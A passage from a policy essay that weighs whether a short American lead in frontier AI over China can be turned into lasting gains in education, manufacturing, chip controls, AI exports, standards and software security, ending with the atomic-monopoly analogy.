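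The information a tutoring program has about a student may also matter more than the model behind it. The British pupils' tutor had records of what each had studied and struggled with over the previous 20 weeks. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes an experiment with close to 800 Taiwanese high-school students learning to program. All used the same AI tutor, but half got problems in a fixed order, while a separate algorithm adjusted the difficulty for the other half as they worked. The second group did better on the final exam. A country could copy that method without having the best language model.

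Future models may be better at getting students to talk to them. Oreopoulos and Low say that voice, vision, memory of the student and starting the conversation might help. However, they saw no change in how often students wrote to Khan Academy's tutor when it began opening automatically in January 2026. If one of the other features does work, Chinese companies could probably add it to slightly older models.

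The free chatbot in Nigeria ran on a model that was more than a year old. Schools anywhere can now use open-weight models, many of which outperform it. Cost is not a serious barrier in rich countries either. Oreopoulos and Low put the Khanmigo programme at roughly $15 per student a year, so covering the roughly 50 million students in American public schools would cost about $750 million a year. It is harder to find time in the school day, train teachers and get students to use the tutor, and a lead in frontier models does little to solve any of these problems.

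### How long the conversion takes

A country that began in December 2026 might need two years to choose an AI tutor, train teachers and fit it into lessons. Khan Academy launched its tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023 and was still redesigning it in 2026 because most students made little use of it. If students then needed three years of better teaching to gain much, the first to benefit would leave school around the end of 2031.

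Since a working life lasts about 40 years, each year's school-leavers replace around 2.5 percent of the workforce. By the end of 2041, about a quarter of workers would have had the better schooling. If it had raised their skills by a lasting 0.2 standard deviations, which is optimistic given the Tennessee results, they might produce 2 to 4 percent more, since economists often estimate that one standard deviation of skill adds 10 to 20 percent to wages. Output per worker across the economy would then be 0.5 to 1 percent higher.

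That gives a conversion time of about 15 years, so, as with drugs, a rival that moved slightly faster would cancel a seven-month lead. Most of the gains would at least stay in the country, because most people work in the country where they went to school.

### Training people to use AI

Schools also teach people how to use AI, and this could bring benefits much sooner. Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gets more from a general-purpose technology when many of its workers know how to apply it. Students in the Nigerian trial improved their knowledge of AI by 0.31 standard deviations, more than they improved in English or digital skills. If the leading country trained its workers while its models were ahead, its firms could use new models as soon as they came out, and a lead of a few months would be worth more.

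This argument applies better to adults than to children. A company can teach an accountant to work with an AI agent in a few months, so the conversion time might be a year or two. A twelve-year-old who learns to use today's chatbot will start work in the 2030s with very different tools. General skills, such as knowing when an answer looks wrong, will last longer, but a student who relies on AI too early may not acquire them. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani worries that people who use AI as a "crutch" won't build the fundamental skills they need to use it effectively later.

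The case for training workers to use AI doesn't depend much on leading, either. They can practise on any good model, and most of what they learn about checking its output and dividing up tasks should carry over to the next one. Training in China will prepare workers to use Chinese models, and American ones if they can get them. The American lead would add most in jobs where only the newest models are reliable enough to be useful, because workers without those models can't yet learn to use AI for them.

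## What a lead could do for industry

A short lead in AI might benefit industry soonest, because a factory can start using a better model without waiting for clinical trials or for students to grow up. Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to revive industries that have fallen behind, but they don't define revival, and its possible meanings lead to different policies.

### What would count as a revival

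A government might want more output, higher productivity, more factory jobs, or a secure supply of goods that a rival could withhold. It can gain some of these while losing others. American factories make somewhat more than they did in 2000 with about a quarter fewer workers, and AI could widen this gap between output and employment. If each worker produced 10 percent more and sales stayed the same, a plant would need about 9 percent fewer workers.

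Securing supply can lower productivity. China has cut off processed rare earths and magnets during trade disputes, as Sullivan points out, so the United States has a good reason to pay for American magnet factories. But if their magnets cost more than Chinese ones, the United States will use more labour and equipment to get the same goods. Sullivan's goal is diversification, and a magnet factory in Japan would also serve that goal, though it would create no American jobs.

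### Where AI could help a factory

Engineers can use AI to propose a part or a chip, simulate how it will behave and revise it many times before building it. Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, leads a project to design microchips this way for use in extreme cold and high radiation, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

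Camera systems on a production line can learn to spot defects that inspectors miss. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, explain that training such a system costs a lot but using it to check one more product costs very little, so plants with higher output gain more from it. Other systems adjust a machine's settings by trial and error. Some trials waste output, and the system learns faster when the plant makes more units.

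Better software also makes robots useful to more factories. A traditional industrial robot repeats a fixed movement, so every part has to arrive in the same position, while a robot with machine vision can find a part lying loose in a box. The International Federation of Robotics adds in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that easier programming lowers the cost of installing robots and attracts new kinds of customers.

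AI can speed up the search for new materials by predicting which candidate compounds are worth making. The University of Illinois leads a project to design molecules that would extract rare earths from domestic sources more efficiently. But as with drugs, AI shortens the search more than the testing that follows. When the White House launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it estimated that a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to get from first research to first use.

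A lead in general-purpose models probably helps small manufacturers most. A firm with 40 employees can't hire people to build its own AI systems, but it can ask a chatbot to write the program for a machine tool or explain an error message, and a better model will get more of these jobs right. Large plants depend more on specialised systems trained on data from their own machines, so a lead in general models helps them less.

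### What Washington has started

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, federal support for new manufacturing technologies, and talks with industry about supply problems facing American makers of robots and drones. It also called for training more electricians and cooling technicians. Most of these steps would help companies build AI infrastructure, and the plan set no targets for factory output or jobs.

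*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, by RAND researchers Mazarr and Agachi (2025), argues that plans like this one, which concentrate on the technology, don't amount to a national strategy. It reviews existing AI strategies, sets out six archetypal strategies to help policymakers think more broadly, and recommends starting with "no-regret" steps that could be the foundation of a comprehensive strategy. Mazarr and Agachi expect AI to add to national power through its use in thousands of business, government and military tasks, perhaps more slowly than some enthusiasts claim. Mazarr has since argued on a RAND podcast that a country's success may depend more on AI's social effects than on the technology.

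Training technicians would be worthwhile even if AI progress stalls, because factories will need them anyway. Subsidising factories that depend on fully autonomous robots would pay off only if those robots become available.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads, is the government's largest attempt to turn AI into discoveries that industry could use. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Darío Gil, who runs the mission, applies that aim to all American research and development, about $1 trillion a year. Gil and the laboratory directors avoid naming one achievement that would count as success, and economists have no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so it may be hard to tell in 2035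 whether the mission worked.

The Genesis Mission has little money for that goal. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The total is less than 1 percent of one year's research spending. Gil says a shortage of funding limits the mission. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027, but both houses of Congress refused, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Zhang notes reports that Gil's office is diverting funds from other research to the mission, which Gil disputes.

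In its first year, the mission received more than 5,000 proposals and began 297 projects. In October the Department of Energy gave 12 of its teams $159 million for a second phase, or about $13 million each. Besides the chip and rare-earth projects, the funded work includes a simulation of an experimental fusion machine and a system for managing underground geothermal reservoirs. The mission has also launched a shared computing platform and prepared hundreds of datasets for AI, though Gil says much work on data and scientific instruments remains. Industry will benefit only after the projects produce discoveries and somebody builds factories to use them.

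### A Warp Speed for factories

Sullivan wants the government to work directly on production. He argues that when factories leave a country, the knowledge of how to run them well leaves too, and the country eventually becomes worse at inventing things. The mobilisation he proposes for batteries, drones, robots and factory AI would especially help small and midsize manufacturers, which lack the money and expertise to modernise on their own.

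American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed* calls the program a triumph of industrial policy as well as public health. Robertson and Wu (2023), in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, attribute its success to partnerships with companies, good coordination and clear leadership. They advise anyone who wants to copy it to check first whether the basic science is ready. The science behind batteries and factory robots is clearly ready, because companies already make both in large numbers.

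The comparison also fails because Warp Speed needed enough doses of a few products, and no foreign supplier was selling the same vaccines for less. An American battery maker would have to compete for as long as it stayed in business with Chinese companies, which make more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. If an American battery costs $90 to make and an equivalent Chinese one costs $60, a price floor of $90 means American customers pay an extra $30 for each battery until domestic costs fall. AI would shorten that period only if it cut costs faster in American factories than in Chinese ones.

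Sullivan accepts that the work "will take decades, not years". He thinks investors neglect factories because software offers higher returns, so he would encourage investment in them with tax credits, loan guarantees and risk insurance. He would also put tariffs on Chinese goods in strategic industries such as electric vehicles and chips.

The government would have to decide which industries are strategic, or every industry would ask for help. Sullivan cites the scholar Chris Miller's criteria, which favour industries that matter for national security, tend towards monopoly, are hard to rebuild in a crisis and benefit many other firms. The car industry meets these criteria fairly well. Carmakers helped produce ventilators during the pandemic, and they buy large amounts of steel, aluminium, glass and electronics.

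### What happened when plants adopted AI

McElheran and colleagues have the best evidence on what AI does inside American factories. They worked with the US Census Bureau on a compulsory 2021 survey of plants, which 68 percent answered. The survey asked managers whether they used AI for any of six activities, including quality control, maintenance and scheduling, and which technologies they had. A second dataset combined a survey about AI use in 2017 with performance records for about 55,000 manufacturing firms, so the researchers could compare each firm with its own past.

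Only 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants used any AI at the time, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), a companion paper by McElheran and colleagues. Managers who hadn't adopted it mainly blamed cost, the lack of a clear use and a shortage of skills, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). The institute also notes that plants with higher labour productivity in 2019 were less likely to have adopted AI by 2021.

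The researchers measured total factor productivity, a plant's output from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. A one-standard-deviation increase in a plant's use of AI was associated with 1.33 percent lower productivity, after allowing for many other differences between plants. They then used a statistical method that isolates plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had enough expertise in it. In that group, AI lowered productivity by about 44 percent. McElheran and colleagues don't apply this figure to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted AI anyway, and a loss that large is hard to treat as a forecast for any firm. But it suggests that the least prepared plants lose much more than the average plant.

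Adopters also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, as one would expect of factories that were reorganising. Older plants suffered much of the loss. About half of their loss was associated with a decline in structured management practices, such as regular reviews of performance figures and production targets that everyone knows. AI may have disrupted workers' routines for reporting and fixing problems when the new system could not yet do this as well.

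Firms did better later. Greater use of AI was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent over four years, while manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5 percent of its jobs. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve.

The later gains were measured only in firms that survived, so they probably overstate what a typical adopter can expect. McElheran and colleagues also could not tell when the gains overtake the losses, because they did not know what year each plant adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022. The AI they studied predates ChatGPT. Today's models may be easier to install, because staff can ask them questions in plain language, but McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption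 in manufacturing firms* that AI "isn't plug-and-play", and a plant would still have to reorganise around them.

The findings complicate Sullivan's plan because many of the small plants he wants to help lack expertise. A subsidy that paid only for machines could push them into adopting AI before they were ready, so the programme would also need to pay for training and perhaps help firms survive the early losses. The researchers also estimate that plants without AI were about 40 percent more productive per worker if another plant in the same firm used it. That figure is surprisingly high, but large firms probably do pass on some of what they learn from one plant to another, an advantage that a firm with one plant doesn't have.

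### Robots in China and the United States

Robots are the easiest part of factory automation to count, though many of them use no AI.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 |
| Change from 2024 | +20% | +12% |
| Installed in the car industry in 2025 | 78,900 | 13,500 |
| Robots in use in factories in 2024 | about 2 million | 393,700 |
| New robots in 2025 per 10,000 factory workers | about 30 | about 30 |

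The installation totals come from the International Federation of Robotics, the Chinese car figure from Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and the number of robots in American factories from Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025). The last row is a rough calculation. China has about 2 million robots, and the federation counts 166 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, which implies about 120 million such workers. The United States has about 12.6 million.

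China installed nine times as many robots as the United States, and 59 percent of the world's new robots, because its manufacturing sector is so much larger. It has nearly ten times as many factory workers, so the two countries added robots at about the same rate per worker. The United States still has more robots per worker overall.

That size is still an advantage, since it gives Chinese robot makers a large home market. They sold 195,000 robots there in 2025, or 55 percent of the total. Their share fell from 57 percent in 2024 because foreign companies' sales grew faster. The federation's president credits China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, though the federation represents robot makers, which stand to benefit from such strategies. China's new five-year plan, which runs to 2030, directs AI research towards physical uses such as robots.

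The American increase is weak evidence of an industrial revival. The growth came mainly from the food industry and from users outside manufacturing, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The car industry, the largest American user of robots, bought 1 percent fewer than the year before.

### What the AI boom has done for output

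The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This figure covers the whole business economy, and output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment or run their existing equipment harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes both effects. That measure grew by only 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent.

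Federal Reserve staff economists agree that AI has had little effect on productivity so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) trace most of the recent improvement in productivity to causes that predate generative AI, and find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect large gains eventually.

AI's clearest effect on output has come from companies building data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without this construction. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Furman finds that the building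 boom raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. These estimates leave out any productivity gains from the AI that runs in the data centres.

Most of the factories that benefit are therefore abroad. The economist Paul Krugman suggests that Taiwan and South Korea would feel most of the effects of a fall in data-centre spending (International Business Times UK, *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*).

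### Whether the boom crowds industry out

American companies are also building fewer ordinary factories. Furman reports that factory construction fell 22 percent over the past year after adjusting for costs. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, calls this a "two-speed expansion", with AI-related industries growing quickly while manufacturing and construction lag.

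The boom could be causing part of this decline by making it more expensive to borrow for a new factory. The economy was already near full employment and inflation was above target, so the Federal Reserve has to offset some of the extra demand with higher interest rates. Fortune (2025) reported in October Furman's very rough estimate that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced growth in other parts of the economy equal to about half of what the boom added.

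Higher electricity prices do the most harm to industries that use a lot of power, such as aluminium and chemicals. Building more power plants would ease the problem, and spending on power construction rose 6 percent over the past year, probably partly for data centres. Memory chips have become more expensive too, and makers of cars, appliances and industrial machines have to bid for them against some of the richest companies in the world. Carollo and colleagues find that price increases for data-centre components and software have been large enough to push up overall inflation.

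The evidence on skilled labour is weaker. Data centres and factories both need electricians and cooling technicians, and the AI Action Plan's call to train more of them suggests the government expects a shortage. But it is hard to say how many of the people now working on data centres would otherwise be building factories.

AI is only one possible cause of the fall in factory construction. Construction rose steeply after Congress subsidised chip and clean-energy plants in 2022, and some of those plants are now finished. Tariffs also favour data centres. The Cato Institute notes that servers and other AI equipment enter the country almost free of tariffs, while tariffs on other goods have risen sharply. A company importing factory machinery may therefore pay a tax that a data-centre builder avoids.

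So far, the boom has probably hurt American manufacturers outside the AI supply chain more than it has helped them. That could change once they use the new computing power. A machine-tool company that pays more for electricity this year might still gain if AI later cuts its design costs, and the new power plants will still be available if demand from data centres falls.

### Better models or more factories

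American manufacturers add about $2.9 trillion of value a year and Chinese manufacturers about $4.7 trillion. If AI raised both figures by 10 percent, the United States would gain $290 billion and China $470 billion. To match China's gain, the United States would need a 16 percent increase.

A model seven months newer is unlikely to make that much difference by itself. McElheran and colleagues' findings on age, skills and management suggest that two plants can get very different results from the same technology. A country with more production also gets more data to train its systems and more units over which to spread the cost. This supports Jeffrey Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention, and China's AI+ plan is meant to exploit the advantage of greater production.

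The result is reversed per person, with the same 10 percent worth about $850 to each American and $330 to each person in China. A government that mainly wants prosperity could be content with that, while one that worries about how many drones or ships its rival can build would look at the totals.

A country gains more from a lead in AI when most of a product's value lies in its design, as with advanced chips. An American company can use the best AI to design a chip, pay a Taiwanese factory to make it and keep most of the profit. That raises American incomes but creates few factory jobs in America, and the chip supply still depends on Taiwan.

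A lead in models would matter most if only the leader's AI could run robots reliably enough to replace most assembly workers. Cheap labour would then be a much smaller advantage, and American companies could afford to make goods at home that they now import. But if Chinese companies had equally good AI seven months later, they would catch up before most new American factories had opened. They could also add the robots to their existing plants and supplier networks.

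### How long the conversion takes

An existing plant can install AI software within months, but the American evidence suggests the gains take longer. McElheran and colleagues measured later growth over four years, so about four years is a reasonable guess for the whole conversion. A new factory might take six years, with three or four for permits and construction and the rest for learning to run it well. Permits alone sometimes take longer than that. Reviving a whole industry, including its suppliers and trained workers, would take at least ten years, since even China's robotics strategy has taken that long.

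To cancel out a seven-month US lead, China would have to work about 15 percent faster when upgrading an existing plant, about 10 percent faster when building a new factory, and 6 percent faster when building a whole industry. The lead therefore helps most with upgrading existing plants, but China has many more of them.

The J-curve also reduces the value of starting early. American plants that adopted a new system seven months before their Chinese competitors would suffer the early losses first, and might be less productive than those competitors for a year or more. Chinese managers could learn from the American failures. The head start would benefit the American plants only once they had recovered, and some of the weaker ones might close before then.

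## Whether a temporary lead can be made to last

A seven-month lead is too short to finish developing a drug, building a factory or reforming schools before the rival has an equally good model. It could still matter for decades, but only if the leader used those months to gain something that would keep its value after the rival caught up, such as a patent or foreign customers who find it hard to leave.

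### Lead against conversion time

The table compares leads of seven and 24 months with the rough conversion times for medicines, education, industry and software security. Seven months is about the average American lead over China since 2023, and 24 months is the top of the range Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in. The last two columns give the share of the work the leader would have finished by the time its rival got an equally good model, assuming steady progress.

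| Use of the lead | Conversion time | Done after 7 months | Done after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one serious software flaw | 2 weeks | all | all |
| Finding a drug candidate to patent | 13 to 18 months | about half | all |
| Training adult workers to use AI | 1 to 2 years | 30 to 60% | all |
| Upgrading an existing factory | 4 years | 15% | 50% |
| Building a new factory | 6 years | 10% | 33% |
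| Reviving a whole industry | at least 10 years | 6% at most | 20% at most |
| Bringing a new drug to patients | 13 years | 4% | 15% |
| Giving a quarter of workers better schooling | 15 years | 4% | 13% |

A seven-month lead is long enough to complete only the software fix. A 24-month lead also leaves time for patents and trained workers, but not for any of the larger projects, so the head start on those would be temporary.

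A patent can hold rivals back long after they have an equally good model. Trained workers give a shorter advantage, since a rival can train its own within a year or two. Patents are therefore the best reason, at least in medicine, to prefer a 24-month lead to a seven-month one.

A country can also try to make the lead itself longer, through faster research or control of chips.

### Whether research gains compound

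Anthropic expects a lead to widen because the best models help build their successors. Whether that happens depends on how fast the rival can copy. A larger lead gives the leader better models for AI research, but it also gives the rival more to copy, and copying a discovery is usually cheaper than making it.

Suppose the leader is *G* months ahead, and that each year its extra chips add *s* months to the gap, its better AI researchers add *aG*, and copying removes *cG*. The gap then changes by *s* + (*a* − *c*)*G* months a year. If *c* is larger than *a*, the gap settles at *s* / (*c* − *a*) months. If *a* is at least as large as *c*, the gap keeps growing, as Anthropic hopes.

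The gap has not grown steadily since 2023, which suggests that copying has been the stronger force so far. If chips add six months a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a steady gap of seven months implies that *c* − *a* is about 0.86. If AI researchers improved enough to bring that down to 0.4, the gap would eventually settle at 15 months, but after two years it would be only about 11 months.

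The model's result is less encouraging for World Six. If AI progress levelled off, extra chips would stop adding to the gap, and at 0.86 the gap would halve about every ten months. World Six assumes that copying is hard, which would slow the decline but not stop it. A lead that depends on research would then be most useful early, while the leader could still convert it into something else.

### How long control of chips could last

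Control of chips may be the strongest way to make a lead last, because the United States and its allies make the best chips and the machines that produce them. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese chipmakers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If the projection is right, the gap in chip production will widen for at least another year.

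In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against one of the main ways round the controls. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that they will be diverted to other buyers. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they report what they are doing.

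The same department had relaxed its rules on selling chips to China in January. Lawfare argues that such inconsistency has let China legally stockpile chipmaking equipment whenever the rules were loose. American controls were steadier during the Cold War, partly because technology companies depended on Washington for money. In 1960, the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development, and businesses 33 percent. Today's chip and AI companies have other customers and more freedom to press for looser rules.

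Chip controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and Beijing apparently limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to encourage this. If Chinese factories learn to make competitive chips, the American advantage will shrink even if Washington enforces the controls well. The controls can prolong the lead by years, perhaps many, but to make it last the United States would have to use that time to build an advantage that doesn't depend on them.

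### Tying in foreign customers

A government that runs its tax office on American AI would have to rewrite software, move data and retrain staff to change supplier. Economists call these switching costs, and they can keep a customer from leaving even after a competitor's product has become just as good.

In Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote American AI abroad. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* explains that each export package covers the "full stack", from chips and servers to data systems, models, security and cloud services. The Commerce Department launched the programme that October and took applications from groups of companies between April and June 2026. It received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

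The department chose 33 of these groups on 16 November, after changing "AI" to "SI", for "super intelligence", in the programme's name. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the chosen groups get faster export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. Only 19 companies lead the 33 groups. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* notes that selection brings government support but no export contract.

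The programme therefore took almost 16 months to produce a list of approved sellers, more than twice as long as a seven-month lead. American companies were already selling AI abroad, and it isn't clear how much the programme will add. Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) warned in June that the programme might mostly take credit for deals that would have happened anyway. The first project the programme promoted was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally whose companies already buy from American suppliers.

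Just Security argues that Washington should concentrate on large countries that might otherwise choose Chinese systems. But it says these are also the countries that most want to keep both suppliers available, and that a package with an American government label makes dependence more visible. On 30 November, the department addressed one of Just Security's criticisms by opening a second route for companies that want help with a single deal and don't offer the full stack.

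Switching costs also matter less when a government badly wants to leave a supplier. France put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud, then moved it to a French supplier after years of controversy over whether American authorities could access the data.

Direct sales of chips may create stronger ties. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a U.S. agreement to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 200,000 would go to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, and the rest to Qatar's national AI company. The United States sets conditions on who may use them. Chips also become outdated, so Qatar will need to keep buying them from some supplier. But Qatar can run Chinese models on American chips unless the conditions forbid it, so selling chips doesn't secure the market for American models.

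### The Chinese alternative

China's strongest competing offer is a free model that customers can download. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the usage among its top models in 2026, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Alibaba's Qwen, although the Emirates is a major buyer of American chips.

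OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the shift because its customers can change models easily and many care about price. Anthropic says large companies still use Chinese open-weight models less than they use the best private ones. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but a bank with strict security requirements might well prefer a supplier it can call when something breaks.

An open-weight model also protects its users from being cut off. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two best models, and the company withdrew the models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. The department later reversed the order. A government that had downloaded Qwen could have kept using it throughout.

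Open weights don't give China much of a hold on the developers who use them. A developer who has downloaded one model can download a better one next month from any country. To lock developers in, China would also have to supply the data centres, cloud services and maintenance, as Huawei did with telephone networks. Its shortage of chips makes that harder. Competition over models may therefore leave neither the United States nor China with captive customers, while a country that supplies data centres has a better chance of keeping its customers.

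### Setting the standards

A country might also keep an advantage by getting others to adopt its technical standards. The International Trade Administration said in April that it wanted the next generation of AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values". In 1985 the economist Paul David gave the classic example of lock-in, arguing that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had already learned it, even though better layouts existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed in 1990 that the alternatives were better, so the case is weaker evidence for lock-in than people often assume.

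A standard helps its inventor most when competitors can't use it. Developers have written AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA software since 2007, and it runs only on Nvidia's chips, so a competitor has to offer a chip good enough to justify rewriting those programs. By contrast, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to other software, was adopted by OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies such as Alibaba. This wide adoption makes it easier for a customer to replace an American model with a Chinese one.

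The US government therefore has to choose between standards that spread widely and standards that tie customers to American suppliers. This trade-off is weaker for safety standards, because the United States might benefit if Chinese companies used the same tests. Such standards could outlast an American lead because their use wouldn't depend on any country being ahead.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

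Securing software seemed to be the use of AI most likely to be completed within a short lead, and Anthropic has tried it. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain essential software, to find and fix security flaws before attackers had a model as capable. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries would join. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months, and hoped the project would lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders".

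The partners found flaws quickly but fixed them slowly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic also used the model to check over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow its reporting.

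The two weeks in the table is Anthropic's average for patching a serious flaw. It presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. It also excludes the time spent checking that a flaw is real and the time users take to install the update.

Later figures suggest that clearing the backlog will take years. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic had found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that developers had released more than 9,300 patches by then, equal to about 7 percent of the flaws found. At that pace, fixing the rest would take almost seven more years. However, only about 33,000 of the flaws were serious. The figures also come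 from just 33 organisations, so they leave out much of what other partners fixed.

The record on open-source software looks worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, calls this damning. But Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and the ledger seems incomplete, because VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic.

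The number of people available to repair software flaws limits how fast they get fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the security team of OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic, used to get around nine messages a month and now gets roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools were all reporting the same flaws. In July the White House started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the repairs. Giving maintainers more staff might have helped more than a better AI model.

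### How long Anthropic's advantage lasted

The size of Mythos Preview's lead is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of hacking tests in June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting known flaws, with a range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Some testers had rated the two models about equal, but they had used an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

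Epoch found a less certain improvement in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free usage, so the rise might reflect more searching as well as a better model. Maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, learned of just one minor flaw from Mythos. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Epoch's evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because Mythos raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws were serious.

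The selected organisations had exclusive access only briefly. Two months after the project began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI started its own restricted programmes for security work. Chinese models were slower to catch up. Kimi K3 still trailed in hacking tests in July, and scaling01 does not expect Chinese models to match Mythos Preview's general ability until March 2027.

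The repairs will outlast that lead, since a patched flaw normally stays patched. But programmers will keep writing new flaws, so defenders need continuing access to good models. The benefit is also hard to keep within one country, because a patch to Firefox or Linux protects Chinese users too. A government could try to gain more by keeping a flaw secret, but the secret would be useful only until another researcher found the same flaw. VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. Some of that jump may be overdue record-keeping, but one would expect duplicates to increase as other people's tools improved.

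### The atomic monopoly

A lead might most plausibly give a country a permanent advantage through military power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. That lead lasted 49 months, about twice the upper end of Anthropic's range.

American officials disagreed about how long the US lead in atomic weapons would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the bomb project for the government, predicted that another advanced country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20. In July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

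Groves relied heavily on the scarcity of uranium to preserve the American monopoly. The United States and Britain had bought up the best ore they could find, especially in the Belgian Congo, much as Washington now tries to control advanced chips. But the historian David Holloway shows in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union managed with uranium captured in Germany and poorer ore from eastern Europe and Central Asia. Spies also gave Soviet scientists the American design. Holloway judges that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, so better security would probably have extended the monopoly by no more than two or three years.

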